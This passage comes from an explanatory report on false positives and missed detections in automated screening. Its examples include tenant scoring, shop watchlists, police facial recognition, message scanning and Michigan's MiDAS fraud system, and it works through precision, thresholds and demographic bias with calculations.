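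Other retailers have followed. Biometric Update's *Bunnings introducing facial recognition to 42 New Zealand stores* describes a hardware chain's plan. The commissioner's finding applied only to the Foodstuffs trial as its stores ran it, so a shop that buys similar cameras but omits the two-person check cannot rely on that finding.

### Tenant screening and SafeRent

Tenant-screening companies sell landlords predictions of which applicants will pay the rent. SafeRent Solutions, an American company, scored applicants based partly on their credit history and advised landlords to accept or decline them. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays most of a tenant's rent. The management company refused her because of her SafeRent score. The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that she had responded with references showing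 she had paid her rent on time for 16 years. The management company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

Louis and other applicants sued, arguing that the score put Black and Hispanic applicants with vouchers at a disadvantage because it counted debts unrelated to rent and ignored the voucher. SafeRent answered that landlords made the decisions. As with the SAVE citizenship checks, the supplier held the user responsible, while the user said it could not change the result. In 2023 a federal judge allowed the claim against SafeRent to go ahead, and in 2024 the company settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed that for five years it would not issue scores for applicants with vouchers unless an outside body validated the scores.

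Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided how well the score predicted missed rent. Landlords can reasonably argue that a formula treats applicants more consistently than an agent relying on first impressions. That consistency is a benefit only if the formula measures something relevant. An old credit card debt may be a poor guide to whether someone will pay their rent when a public agency covers most of it.

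### When many firms use the same score

Louis eventually found a flat elsewhere, at a higher rent. People in her position need to find a landlord who judges them differently, which becomes less likely as more landlords buy the same score.

Suppose 1,000 reliable tenants each apply to three landlords, and each landlord wrongly refuses 10% of them. The table below compares landlords whose errors are unrelated with landlords who all rely on the same score.

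| Landlords who wrongly refuse the tenant | Tenants, if errors are unrelated | Tenants, if all use one score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 900 |
| One | 243 | 0 |
| Two | 27 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 100 |

Each column contains 300 wrong refusals, and an audit of any single landlord would find the same 10% error rate. But the shared score leaves 100 people without a home, compared with one when the errors are unrelated.

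Researchers call the shared use of one system "algorithmic monoculture" and the resulting pattern "outcome homogenization". In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure this pattern by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. In the example above, the ratio is 100. In their experiments, systems that shared training data tended to fail the same people more often, so buying from different vendors may not help much if their systems were trained on the same records. In *Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined commercial systems for classifying text, images and speech. Across eleven datasets, the systems all failed on the same cases more often than chance would predict.

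Firms may choose a shared system even when it leaves them worse off as a group. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan model two employers who choose from the same candidates. If both use one ranking, the second employer takes the next name on the list and repeats any mistake in it. With a separate assessment, the second employer might notice someone the ranking undervalued. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that sharing a ranking can lower the average quality of the people hired, even when the ranking is more accurate than either employer's own judgement and each employer individually does better by using it.

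None of these studies followed real tenants from one refusal to the next. The comparison with unrelated errors is also idealised, because landlords who judge for themselves may share the same prejudices and read the same credit files. The size of the added harm in housing is therefore unknown, though the mechanism is hard to dispute.

Shop watchlists can spread an error more directly, because one entry may follow a person into many stores. In 2022 the campaign group Big Brother Watch complained that shoppers could be barred from several British supermarkets at once. The retailer, Southern Co-op, kept a list of people it had itself identified as offenders, who did not need a criminal conviction to be included (Fortune, 2022). A shared list works as intended against a violent repeat offender, but it also prevents someone listed by mistake from avoiding the problem by shopping elsewhere.

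Facewatch now supplies facial recognition to several British chains, including B&M, Sports Direct and Spar. Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems* (2026) reports that the company puts its accuracy at 99.98%. That figure measures how well the software matches faces, so it does not cover people wrongly added to the watchlist, whose faces are matched correctly even though the accusation is false. Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026) reports a former security guard's claim that shops had listed innocent people for malicious reasons. The group had heard from 21 wrongly flagged people in a year, which is surely a minimum.

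In August 2026 Sainsbury's paused its facial recognition system in one London shop after it wrongly flagged a man as a shoplifter. A month earlier, Facewatch had announced a feature that would also alert the police, in an average of four seconds, when it recognised the "worst offenders" (Stan, 2026, *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged*). That is too little time for two members of staff to check a match before the alert goes out.

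## Counting false positives when millions of people are checked

A shopkeeper needs the base rate, the detection rate and the false positive rate to work out how many customers Facewatch's system will wrongly flag and what share of its flags will be right, which is its precision. Neither can be calculated from the advertised accuracy of 99.98% alone.

Suppose a system checks 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 are offenders. It flags 90% of the offenders, or 900 people. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000, or 9,990 people. Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, so precision is about 8%.

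The same calculation works for any system. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here *bd* is the share of all people checked whom the system flags correctly, and (1 − *b*)*f* is the share whom it flags wrongly. As offenders become rarer, the first term shrinks while the second hardly changes. The table below keeps the detection rate at 90% and the false positive rate at 1%.

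| Offenders per million people | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

A vendor that tests its product on a sample in which half the people are offenders would find a precision of 99%, which would be correct for that sample. The precision would be much lower on a street, where far fewer of the people checked are offenders.

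The vendor could also call the system in the first example 99% accurate, since it sorts 989,910 of the million people correctly, but a system that never flagged anyone would be 99.9% accurate. Catching every offender would raise precision only from 8% to 9%. To make half the flags right, the vendor would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.09%.

### Similar error rates, opposite results

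Live face recognition in London produced one false alert for every 315,000 faces scanned in the year to September 2025, a false positive rate of about 0.0003%. The Metropolitan Police scanned 3,147,436 faces that year. The 203 deployments produced 2,077 alerts (Jacques, 2025, *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*), of which ten were false (Metropolitan Police, 2025, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*), giving a precision of 99.5%.

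British Transport Police began its own trial at London stations in February 2026. By June it had scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones (Big Brother Watch, *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations*, 2026). The false alert rate per face was again about 0.0003%, but precision was zero. In August the force said that "no alerts have resulted in a confirmed match" (quoted in Jaffer, *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, 2026).

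Later figures and two other trials show the same pattern. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) gives the railway total, and the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* gives the Croydon total. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026) summarises a Guardian report on Western Australia.

| | Faces scanned | False alerts | Faces per false alert | Arrests |
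|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, year to September 2025 | 3,147,436 | 10 | 315,000 | 962 |
| Croydon fixed cameras, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 1 | 470,000 | 173 |
| London railway stations, from February 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 500,000 | 0 |
| Western Australia, five months of 2026 | 1,380,882 | 9 | 153,000 | 122 |

The Croydon cameras and the station cameras scanned similar numbers of people and produced one false alert each, so their precision differs only because of the number of correct alerts. In London as a whole, the software produced a correct alert for about one face in 1,500. At that rate, scanning half a million rail passengers would have produced more than 300 correct alerts.

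There are two possible reasons why they produced none, and the published counts cannot separate them. The base rate may have been low, meaning that few people on the watchlist walked past. Jaffer reports that the railway list covers serious offences such as robbery, knife crime and sexual assault, whereas the Met's list also includes people who have missed a court date or broken a condition. Alternatively, the detection rate may have been low. The transport police say they set a "deliberately high threshold" to avoid misidentifying people, which also makes the software more likely to miss someone on the list. During the deployments officers made 13 arrests without help from the software and found four people wanted by other forces. If any of those four were on the watchlist and had passed the camera, the system missed them. The force could check this and publish the answer.

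One false alert is also very little evidence of how often the system makes mistakes. With one mistake in 500,000 scans, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 90,000 to one in several million. "Zero precision" means only that the system's single alert was wrong. The absence of any correct alert in half a million scans is much stronger evidence, and suggests that the rate of correct alerts at the stations was probably less than a hundredth of London's. Liang puts the cost of the trial at £320,000, and the force has extended the trial to November and into Underground stations.

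London's own figure looks more solid because the rate for January to August 2026 was almost the same as the year before. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists deployments in those months that add up to about 4.0 million faces, 2,370 alerts and 13 confirmed false alerts. The force also counts a few dozen "unconfirmed" alerts as true. If all of those were false, precision would still be about 98%.

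These rates do not apply to other software or watchlists. A list ten times as long gives about ten times as many chances of a false match. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested a rival product at a threshold that some forces have used. The product's false alert rate was one in 57,000 with 1,800 images on the list and one in 5,700 with 18,000, which is about the length of the Met's list. At the higher rate, London's 3.1 million scans would have produced about 550 false alerts instead of ten.

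### Per face, per alert or per stop

Police forces usually divide false alerts by faces scanned. This gives the smallest available figure, and it is the right one for a passer-by who wants to know the chance of being wrongly flagged on a single walk past the camera. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know instead the chance that this alert is wrong.

False alerts can be a much larger share of alerts than of faces scanned. On 3 August 2026 the Metropolitan Police scanned 3,500 faces in Cricklewood, north London, and received six alerts, one of them false. The force recorded a "false alert rate" of 0.028% for the day because it divided by the number of faces scanned, but 17% of the alerts were false.

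For the year to September 2025, the choice of denominator gives these results:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts per face scanned | 10 of 3,147,436 | 0.0003% |
| False alerts per alert | 10 of 2,077 | 0.5% |
| False alerts per deployment | 10 over 203 | about one in 20 |
| Alerts without an arrest | 1,115 of 2,077 | 54% |

The last line, which assumes one arrest per alert, shows how Big Brother Watch could be right to tell the BBC that most people the software flagged "were not wanted for arrest" while the force was also right to report near-perfect accuracy. The watchlist includes people whom the police may want to check but have no reason to arrest, such as registered sex offenders who are keeping to their conditions. An alert on one of them is a correct identification, even if the check was not worth making. An assessor should therefore not count these people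 as false positives, but should look at what officers did after correct alerts to judge value for money.

The share of stops that involved the wrong person would best measure the burden on innocent people, but the force does not give the total number of stops. Officers did not stop four of the ten people the software wrongly flagged, and spoke to the other six for under five minutes. If officers stopped at least the 962 people they arrested, no more than about 0.6% of stops involved the wrong person. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* adds that eight of the ten were Black, though the force calls the sample very small.

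Police in Western Australia report an error rate of 0.00065%, also calculated per face, but Civil Liberties Australia disputes the method. Bot Mutiny gives no total for alerts, but the force lists 122 arrests, 146 encounters with registered sex offenders and ten welfare checks. If those were all separate alerts, the nine errors would be about 3% of the total, several times the share in London. That is a respectable rate, and quoting it would do the police little harm.

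The share of the Met's live facial recognition alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to calculations from the force's deployment records in SW Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. The early trials that some critics still cite tested a system that London no longer uses.

### The same commuter, 500 times a year

Most published rates describe a single scan. If stations install cameras permanently, the same people will pass them every working day. Someone who passes a camera each morning and evening, 250 days a year, is scanned 500 times.

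At London's rate, a million such commuters would receive about 1,590 false alerts a year:

1,000,000 × 500 × (10 / 3,147,436) ≈ 1,590

If these stops are spread evenly, each commuter has a one in 630 chance of being stopped each year, and about a 6% chance over a forty-year working life. This is still not a large risk for most people, since most such stops are short, but it is much larger than a reader would guess from "0.0003%".

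The alerts would not be spread evenly, however. The software makes a false match because a face resembles one on the list, so the same person is likely to be flagged repeatedly. If the 1,590 alerts involved only 100 people, each would be flagged about 16 times a year on average.

The National Physical Laboratory test provides slight evidence that false alerts are concentrated among a few people. It used 401 volunteers, each of whom was supposed to walk past the cameras ten times. With a very long watchlist of 180,000 images, the false alert rate implies about seven false alerts over those walks, but only three volunteers had any. Three people are too few to show how concentrated the errors would be among real commuters, and each volunteer did all ten walks in similar light and the same clothes.

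The Met makes a new watchlist for each deployment and deletes it afterwards, but a person who stays wanted will presumably be on the next one, so their lookalike could be misidentified again. An operator could prevent repeat errors by storing the misidentified person's face and suppressing that match, but it would then be keeping biometric data on someone because they are innocent. Some people might accept this to avoid being stopped again, so it would be sensible to ask them.

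### Scanning private messages for child abuse images

Message scanning involves far more checks than any network of cameras. A messaging service that scanned a billion images a day with a false positive rate of one in 100,000 would wrongly flag 10,000 a day.

The false positive rate depends heavily on the method. To find known abuse images, a provider computes a short code, or hash, from each picture and compares it with the hashes of images that investigators have confirmed as abuse. False matches are rare. To find new images, or adults who are grooming children, the provider has to use a classifier that estimates what a picture or conversation contains, and the classifier makes many more mistakes.

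Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports of suspected child sexual abuse in 2024, mostly from American companies through a US clearing house. It found that 99,375 of them, or 48%, were not relevant under German criminal law. That share is not the software's false discovery rate, because some of the reports started with complaints from users and some concerned material that is illegal in the United States but not in Germany. The remaining reports, more than 106,000, were relevant, and any of them might lead the police to a child who is being abused.

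Irish police figures for 2020, which the Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained, show 4,192 referrals. Officers confirmed 852 of them (20%) as abuse material and classed 471 (11%) as false positives. The other 2,869 (68%) fell into neither group, so a critic can cite the 80% that were not confirmed and a supporter can cite the 11% classed as false.

The European Commission ran into a similar problem in 2022, when it proposed a law that would let authorities order companies to scan messages. Its supporting analysis cited 88% accuracy for Microsoft's grooming-detection tool, meaning that reviewers dismissed 12 of every 100 conversations the tool flagged. The 88% was therefore the tool's precision on whatever mix of conversations Microsoft had examined. Grooming is presumably much rarer among all private conversations in Europe, so the tool's precision would be lower there.

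Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, want different changes to the proposal. In November 2023 Parliament voted to limit scanning orders to people or groups under reasonable suspicion, and to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025 the Council dropped compulsory scanning and backed a permanent legal basis for companies that choose to scan. Parliament's version would raise the base rate among the people whose messages are scanned, and so the precision, but it would miss abusers whom nobody yet suspects. The Council's version would let companies decide whether to scan, and would keep the wider search, which produces more wrong flags.

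### School alerts and weapon scanners

Many American schools pay for software that scans what pupils write on school accounts for signs of violence or self-harm. The Associated Press obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, where the school district used a product called Gaggle. Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework.

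As with DWP's scan of claimants' messages for signs of harm, a precision of about one-third may well be acceptable if a wrong flag only means a counsellor reads an essay, but it is much harder to defend if the school's first response is to call the police.

New York's police tried weapon scanners made by Evolv at subway stations in the summer of 2024. In 2,749 scans, the machines raised 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns. About 4% of scans produced a false alarm, and 91% of alarms were false. With the same rate of false alarms per scan, a school that scanned 1,000 pupils would have more than 40 false alarms every morning, and staff who search that many bags for nothing are likely to become careless.

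### Estimating what a system misses

None of these counts measures how many weapons got through. A guard who hears no alarm does not search the bag, so a missed weapon goes unrecorded unless it is found or used later. The Federal Trade Commission's 2024 complaint against Evolv describes a case in which a pupil carried a seven-inch knife past a school's scanners and stabbed another pupil with it. The school then raised the scanners' sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%, according to the complaint.

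Misses are as much a failure as wrong flags, and they usually harm different people. A wanted man who walks past a camera undetected may attack someone the next day, and a child may stay with an abuser because the system missed an abuse image. An operator that reports only its false positives can reduce that number as far as it likes by flagging almost nobody. The railway trial, with one false alert in half a million scans, would look excellent on that measure.

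Testers can estimate misses with a seeded test, in which they add people or items that the system should find and count how many it does. In 2022 the Met recruited actors, extras and police cadets for the dataset used in the National Physical Laboratory evaluation. Staff photographed them in the style of custody images, sent them through the crowd at five real deployments and scanned a barcode on each person's badge to log every walk. The laboratory later ran the recorded video through the Corsight software with the volunteers' photographs on the watchlist. The software recognised them on 89% of their walks, with results ranging from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus.

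If London's system detects the same share, its 2,067 correct alerts imply that it missed people on the watchlist about 255 times in the year. The true number is probably higher, because the volunteers had recent, well-lit photographs, the weather was bright, and staff had told them not to look down at their phones as they approached. Wanted people may have old photographs and good reasons to hide their faces. British Transport Police also publishes its deployments in advance and offers another route to anyone who does not want to be scanned. These are good safeguards for the public, but they let wanted people avoid the cameras.

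A fraud team can estimate how many claims with errors its system misses by checking a random control sample of the claims the system passed. This is better than inserting invented claims or old cases with known outcomes, and easier than sending actors through the system. Suppose a benefits office has 100,000 claims. Its model flags 5,000, and staff find errors in 2,000 of those. They then check 1,000 claims picked at random from the 95,000 the model passed, and find errors in 30, or 3%. This suggests that the model missed about 2,850 claims with errors, and so detected 2,000 of 4,850, or 41%. Because the sample is random, the true error rate among the passed claims could be anywhere between about 2% and 4%, which puts the detection rate somewhere between a third and a half.

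When a trait is rare, the method requires a very large number of checks. In the example of a million people and 1,000 offenders, the system misses 100 offenders among the 989,110 people it does not flag. Staff who checked 10,000 of those people at random would expect to find about one. An operator can instead check a larger share of the people who scored just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be most common, and a smaller share of the rest, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The operator still needs to check some people with the lowest scores, because an offender who looks nothing like earlier offenders will get a low score.

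## Setting the threshold: police face searches

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses, and with the same software and the same pictures no setting reduces both.

Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a name that comes from radar. Each point on the curve is one possible threshold, with the detection rate on the vertical axis and the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. At the highest threshold the system flags nobody, so the curve starts in the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, the curve climbs towards the top right corner, where the system flags everyone. Random guessing would give a straight line between the two corners. A good system's curve rises almost vertically and then flattens, because lowering the threshold at first finds many more wanted people and adds few false positives, while lowering it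 further adds mostly false positives.

The curve shows which combinations of error rates are available, but the choice among them depends on how often the person sought is present, how much harm each kind of error does, and how many flags staff have time to check properly.

### Searching 19 million custody photographs

British police face this choice when they search the Police National Database for a suspect's face. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV or a phone, and software made by Cognitec lists the most similar custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run about 25,000 of these searches a month against some 19 million images. A trained operator looks through the results, and an investigating officer then reviews any face the operator thinks is a match. Police are supposed to treat a match as a lead, not as evidence.

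In a police face search, the software lists people from a database because they resemble the person in the picture. A false positive may therefore be someone who was nowhere near the crime.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec software with pictures of the same 401 volunteers later used in the laboratory's Corsight evaluation. The laboratory placed a custody-style photograph of each volunteer among about 180,000 real custody images, drawn in equal numbers from Asian, Black and white women and men. It then ran 3,513 searches with other pictures of the volunteers, including phone photographs and selfies. In another 3,914 searches, it left the volunteer's own photograph out of the database, so anyone the software returned was the wrong person. The false positive rate here is the share of those 3,914 searches that returned anyone.

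With no threshold, the right person ranked first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search without a threshold always returns somebody, even when the suspect is not in the database. The table shows the results at five thresholds. The last two columns assume that half of all searches are for someone in the database.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Suspects found per 1,000 searches | False lists per 1,000 searches |
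|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 460 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 487 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 495 | 14 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 498 | 66 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 499 | 163 |

Going from 0.90 to 0.85 finds about 27 more suspects for one more false list. Going from 0.75 to 0.70 finds one or two more suspects for almost 100 more false lists. With *b*, *d* and *f* again standing for the base rate, detection rate and false positive rate, a cut in the threshold is worth making if

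*b* × (rise in *d*) × (value of a right lead) > (1 − *b*) × (rise in *f*) × (cost of a false one)

A force willing to check up to ten false lists for each extra suspect it finds would stop lowering the threshold at 0.80, because the next step down adds about 21 for each one. Detectives in a murder inquiry might gladly check that many. Staff time also limits how low the threshold can go. At 25,000 searches a month, a threshold of 0.80 would produce about 340 false lists, and 0.70 about 4,100.

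The real false positive rates are probably much higher, because the national database holds about a hundred times as many images as the laboratory's and so contains many more lookalikes. If false positives rise in proportion to the number of images, as the laboratory assumes for watchlists, the rate at a threshold of 0.85 would rise from 0.2% to roughly 20%.

### One threshold, different errors for different groups

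These averages hide large differences between groups. At 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. Nearly all of the false positives among Black volunteers were for women.

| Group | False positive rate at 0.80 | Detection rate at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
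| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.90 nobody had a false positive, but the software missed 17% of the Black men it should have found. Raising the threshold therefore removed the disparity in false positives but exposed one in misses. The disparity in misses is less troubling for the people in the database, since a miss does not put anyone under suspicion, but it matters to the victim of a crime that the police then fail to solve.

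The software's false match rate is nearly ten percentage points higher for Black women than for white women. This gap is much stronger evidence of a problem than the ratio of about 100 to 1 that the press often reports. The ratio is unreliable because the white women's rate seems to come from a single false match in about 800 searches.

The number of people wrongly listed in each group also depends on whose faces the police search for. When the laboratory searched for equal numbers of people from all six groups at a threshold of 0.70, Black women were an estimated 37% of the false top matches. When it weighted the searches to follow arrest figures, their share fell to 9%. The laboratory concludes that the choice of faces to search for can matter more than bias in the software. Even so, Black women account for only about 1% of the arrests it used. Asian and Black people together account for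 about 18% of those arrests and 56% of the false top matches. The imbalance would probably be smaller in the real database, where white people are presumably the majority, because white suspects would have more lookalikes.

### Police chiefs raise the threshold and lower it again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the laboratory's report came out. Drawing on internal documents, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

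According to the documents, the higher threshold significantly reduced the bias, but forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". The forces had a reasonable case, because an operator can quickly reject a wrong face, but police may never notice a suspect whom the software doesn't list. By November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from these searches.

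Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, replied that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He added that wrong matches waste police time. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), heard about the bias only in late November 2025. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls the delay "disappointing".

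It is hard to tell whether the forces lost many good leads. On the laboratory's photographs, even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of correct matches, while the forces lost three-quarters of their possible matches. Either most of the lost matches were wrong, or real CCTV images score much lower than the laboratory's clear photographs, so the higher threshold removed many correct matches too. Both are probably true to some extent. The police could find out by following up a random sample of the searches that produced a possible match only at the lower threshold.

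The case for a low threshold also depends on how well officers check the results. In November 2026 the police inspectorate published a review of these searches. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that the review found some investigators did not know a match was only a lead. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face comparison software, says that the police do not always record these searches. Without those records, a force may not know that a wrongful arrest began with a false match, so the lack of reported cases is only weak reassurance.

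The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold, but the Home Office says that at the police's setting the software finds a suspect who is in the database in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where it also made most of its errors on Asian people and Black women. CaraComp reports that 74% of the 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match, which also suggests the threshold has stayed low.

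A low threshold is defensible for rape and murder, where a missed suspect may attack someone else, but harder to defend for minor theft. The police could set the threshold according to the seriousness of the crime, and publish the settings and the share of possible matches that turn out to be right. The government has promised tougher safeguards and an independent watchdog (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

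### Why the gaps arise, and how far newer software closes them

Face recognition software learns from large collections of photographs which features distinguish one person from another. If the collection contains few Black women, the software learns less about how to tell them apart and may give two different women a high resemblance score. Poor lighting can instead cause missed matches, because a badly exposed photograph of a dark-skinned face loses detail, which can lower the score between two pictures of the same person.

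Applying a single threshold to everyone turns these differences in scores into different error rates. With the Cognitec software, the false positive rate was 3.2% for white women at a threshold of 0.75, and still 1.2% for Black women at the higher threshold of 0.85. The same score is therefore weaker evidence of a match for a Black woman than for a white woman, which an officer who sees only the score cannot know.

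The best evidence on the role of training images comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2019 its researchers tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, and were usually highest for people from Africa and East Asia. However, several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. The most likely explanation is that their developers had trained them on more East Asian faces, though NIST could not see the training data.

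Large ratios persist in good recent software. CaraComp, citing a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the top-performing system in March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. These two groups are extremes, and the ratio does not show how many people the errors affect. If the lower rate were one in ten million, the higher one would be about one in 28,000. That might be tolerable when a border gate compares a traveller with one passport photograph, but not when police compare each suspect with millions of faces.

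The software that the Home Office has bought to replace Cognitec's did far better on the British test. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same pictures. Every right match scored at least 3,981 and no wrong match scored above 3,051, so any threshold between the two gave no errors for any group. (Each company has its own scale, so these numbers are not comparable with Cognitec's.)

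The gaps reappear outside that range but are much smaller. At a threshold that gave Idemia an overall false positive rate of 2.0%, the rate was 1.5% for white volunteers and 2.4% for both Asian and Black volunteers. Cognitec's rates at a similar overall level ranged from 0.04% to 5.5%. Black women still had the highest rate with Idemia, at 3.8%, but the laboratory did not find the differences at this threshold statistically significant.

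The new software is unlikely to repeat its perfect laboratory score in use. Even if every search had been independent, finding no false positives in 3,914 searches would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.08%. On a database a hundred times as large, that could mean a wrong match in up to 8% of searches for people who are not in it. Poor pictures would also lower the scores of correct matches. The inspectors found that some officers had submitted blurred images or pictures with several faces. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a "sizeable portion" of Scottish custody images from 2019 to 2024 are unusable for facial recognition. The Home Office planned to try the new software on real searches in early 2026, and the results will be more informative than the laboratory score.

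### When a test is too small to find a gap

The National Physical Laboratory reached a more complicated conclusion about Corsight's live system in March 2026. It tested the system with a watchlist of 180,000 images, much longer than any the police use, so that there would be enough errors to study.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alerts | Volunteers wrongly flagged | False positive rate, Black volunteers | False positive rate, white volunteers |
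|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 27 | 3.52% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 10 | 1.71% | 0.00% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 3 | 0.54% | 0.00% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 | 0.18% | 0.00% |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The laboratory calls the system "equitable" at a threshold of 55 because the difference between ethnic groups was not statistically significant. This means only that chance could plausibly have produced a difference that large. The system wrongly flagged three people, and the laboratory acknowledges that it cannot detect a difference between groups from so few alerts. Its rule still counts a lack of evidence as a pass, so more systems would pass if the test were smaller.

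At a threshold of 50, there were enough errors to make the difference significant. With a watchlist of 18,000 images, the laboratory expects a false alert for about one in 370 Black women who walk past. Police guidance suggests a limit of one in 1,000, so the laboratory judged that combination not equitable. It judged the same threshold acceptable with a watchlist of 1,800, because false alerts would be rare for everyone. A force that quotes the word "equitable" should therefore also give its threshold and watchlist size. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) records that Essex Police paused its live deployments after identifying possible risks of inaccuracy and bias.

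The same difficulty affects the Metropolitan Police's ten false live alerts in the year to September 2025, eight of which involved Black people. In its annual report, quoted by the BBC, the force wrote that any demographic imbalances were "not statistically significant". The quoted passage does not include a statistical test or the share of people scanned who were Black, and statistical significance depends on that share.

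Suppose the software is equally likely to misidentify anyone who walks past. If 40% of those people are Black, the chance that exactly *k* of the ten false alerts involve Black people is

C(10, *k*) × 0.4^*k* × 0.6^(10 − *k*)

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* alerts out of ten. This gives about 1.06% for eight, 0.16% for nine and 0.01% for ten, so eight or more would occur by chance about 1.2% of the time. By the usual convention, which calls a result significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, that is a significant imbalance. If half of those scanned were Black, the figure would be 5.5%, which is just short of significant.

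On this test, the force is right only if at least 49% of the people it scanned were Black. A two-sided test, which also counts an equally unlikely shortage of Black people, lowers that figure to about 44%. Both figures are far above the 13.5% of Londoners who were Black at the 2021 census. But the force does not deploy its cameras evenly across London, and some of the places where it uses them have much larger Black populations.

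Even a significant result would not show that the software is worse at recognising Black faces. If the watchlist contains many Black people, a Black passer-by has more potential lookalikes on it and could be flagged more often even by software that is equally accurate for everyone. The calculation also assumes that the ten alerts are independent, which they would not be if one person had set off several of them.

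More data would help a great deal. The force confirmed 13 more false alerts between January and August 2026. If 18 of the combined 23 alerts involved Black people, roughly the same proportion as before, chance would produce this result only about 0.5% of the time, even in a crowd that was half Black. The force could publish the ethnicity of those 13 people and have observers estimate the ethnic make-up of the crowd at a sample of its deployments.

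## What follows a flag: false debts, refused grants and wrongful arrests

A false positive harms nobody until someone acts on it. If software lists an innocent woman as a possible match for a thief, but a detective finds in ten minutes that she lives a thousand miles away, she may never hear about it. In most of the cases below, the operator acted on the flag without such a check, or relied on a check that repeated the software's mistake.

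### MiDAS: fraud findings that nobody checked

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, software that compared the income claimants reported with the income their employers reported. Employers reported quarterly totals, which MiDAS often spread evenly over the weeks, making honest claimants' reports look false. It then posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed about ten days for a response. Many people had stopped checking those accounts after finding a new job. If they didn't respond, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud and demanded repayment.

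Gilman (2026) reports in *Code and Consequences* that over two years the system accused more than 40,000 people of fraud without any human involvement and added penalties of 400%. A person with an alleged overpayment of $3,000 would owe that plus a $12,000 penalty. More than a thousand people declared bankruptcy, and others missed out on jobs or homes because the debt had damaged their credit. Gilman adds that the wording of the notices led people to admit fraud by accident.

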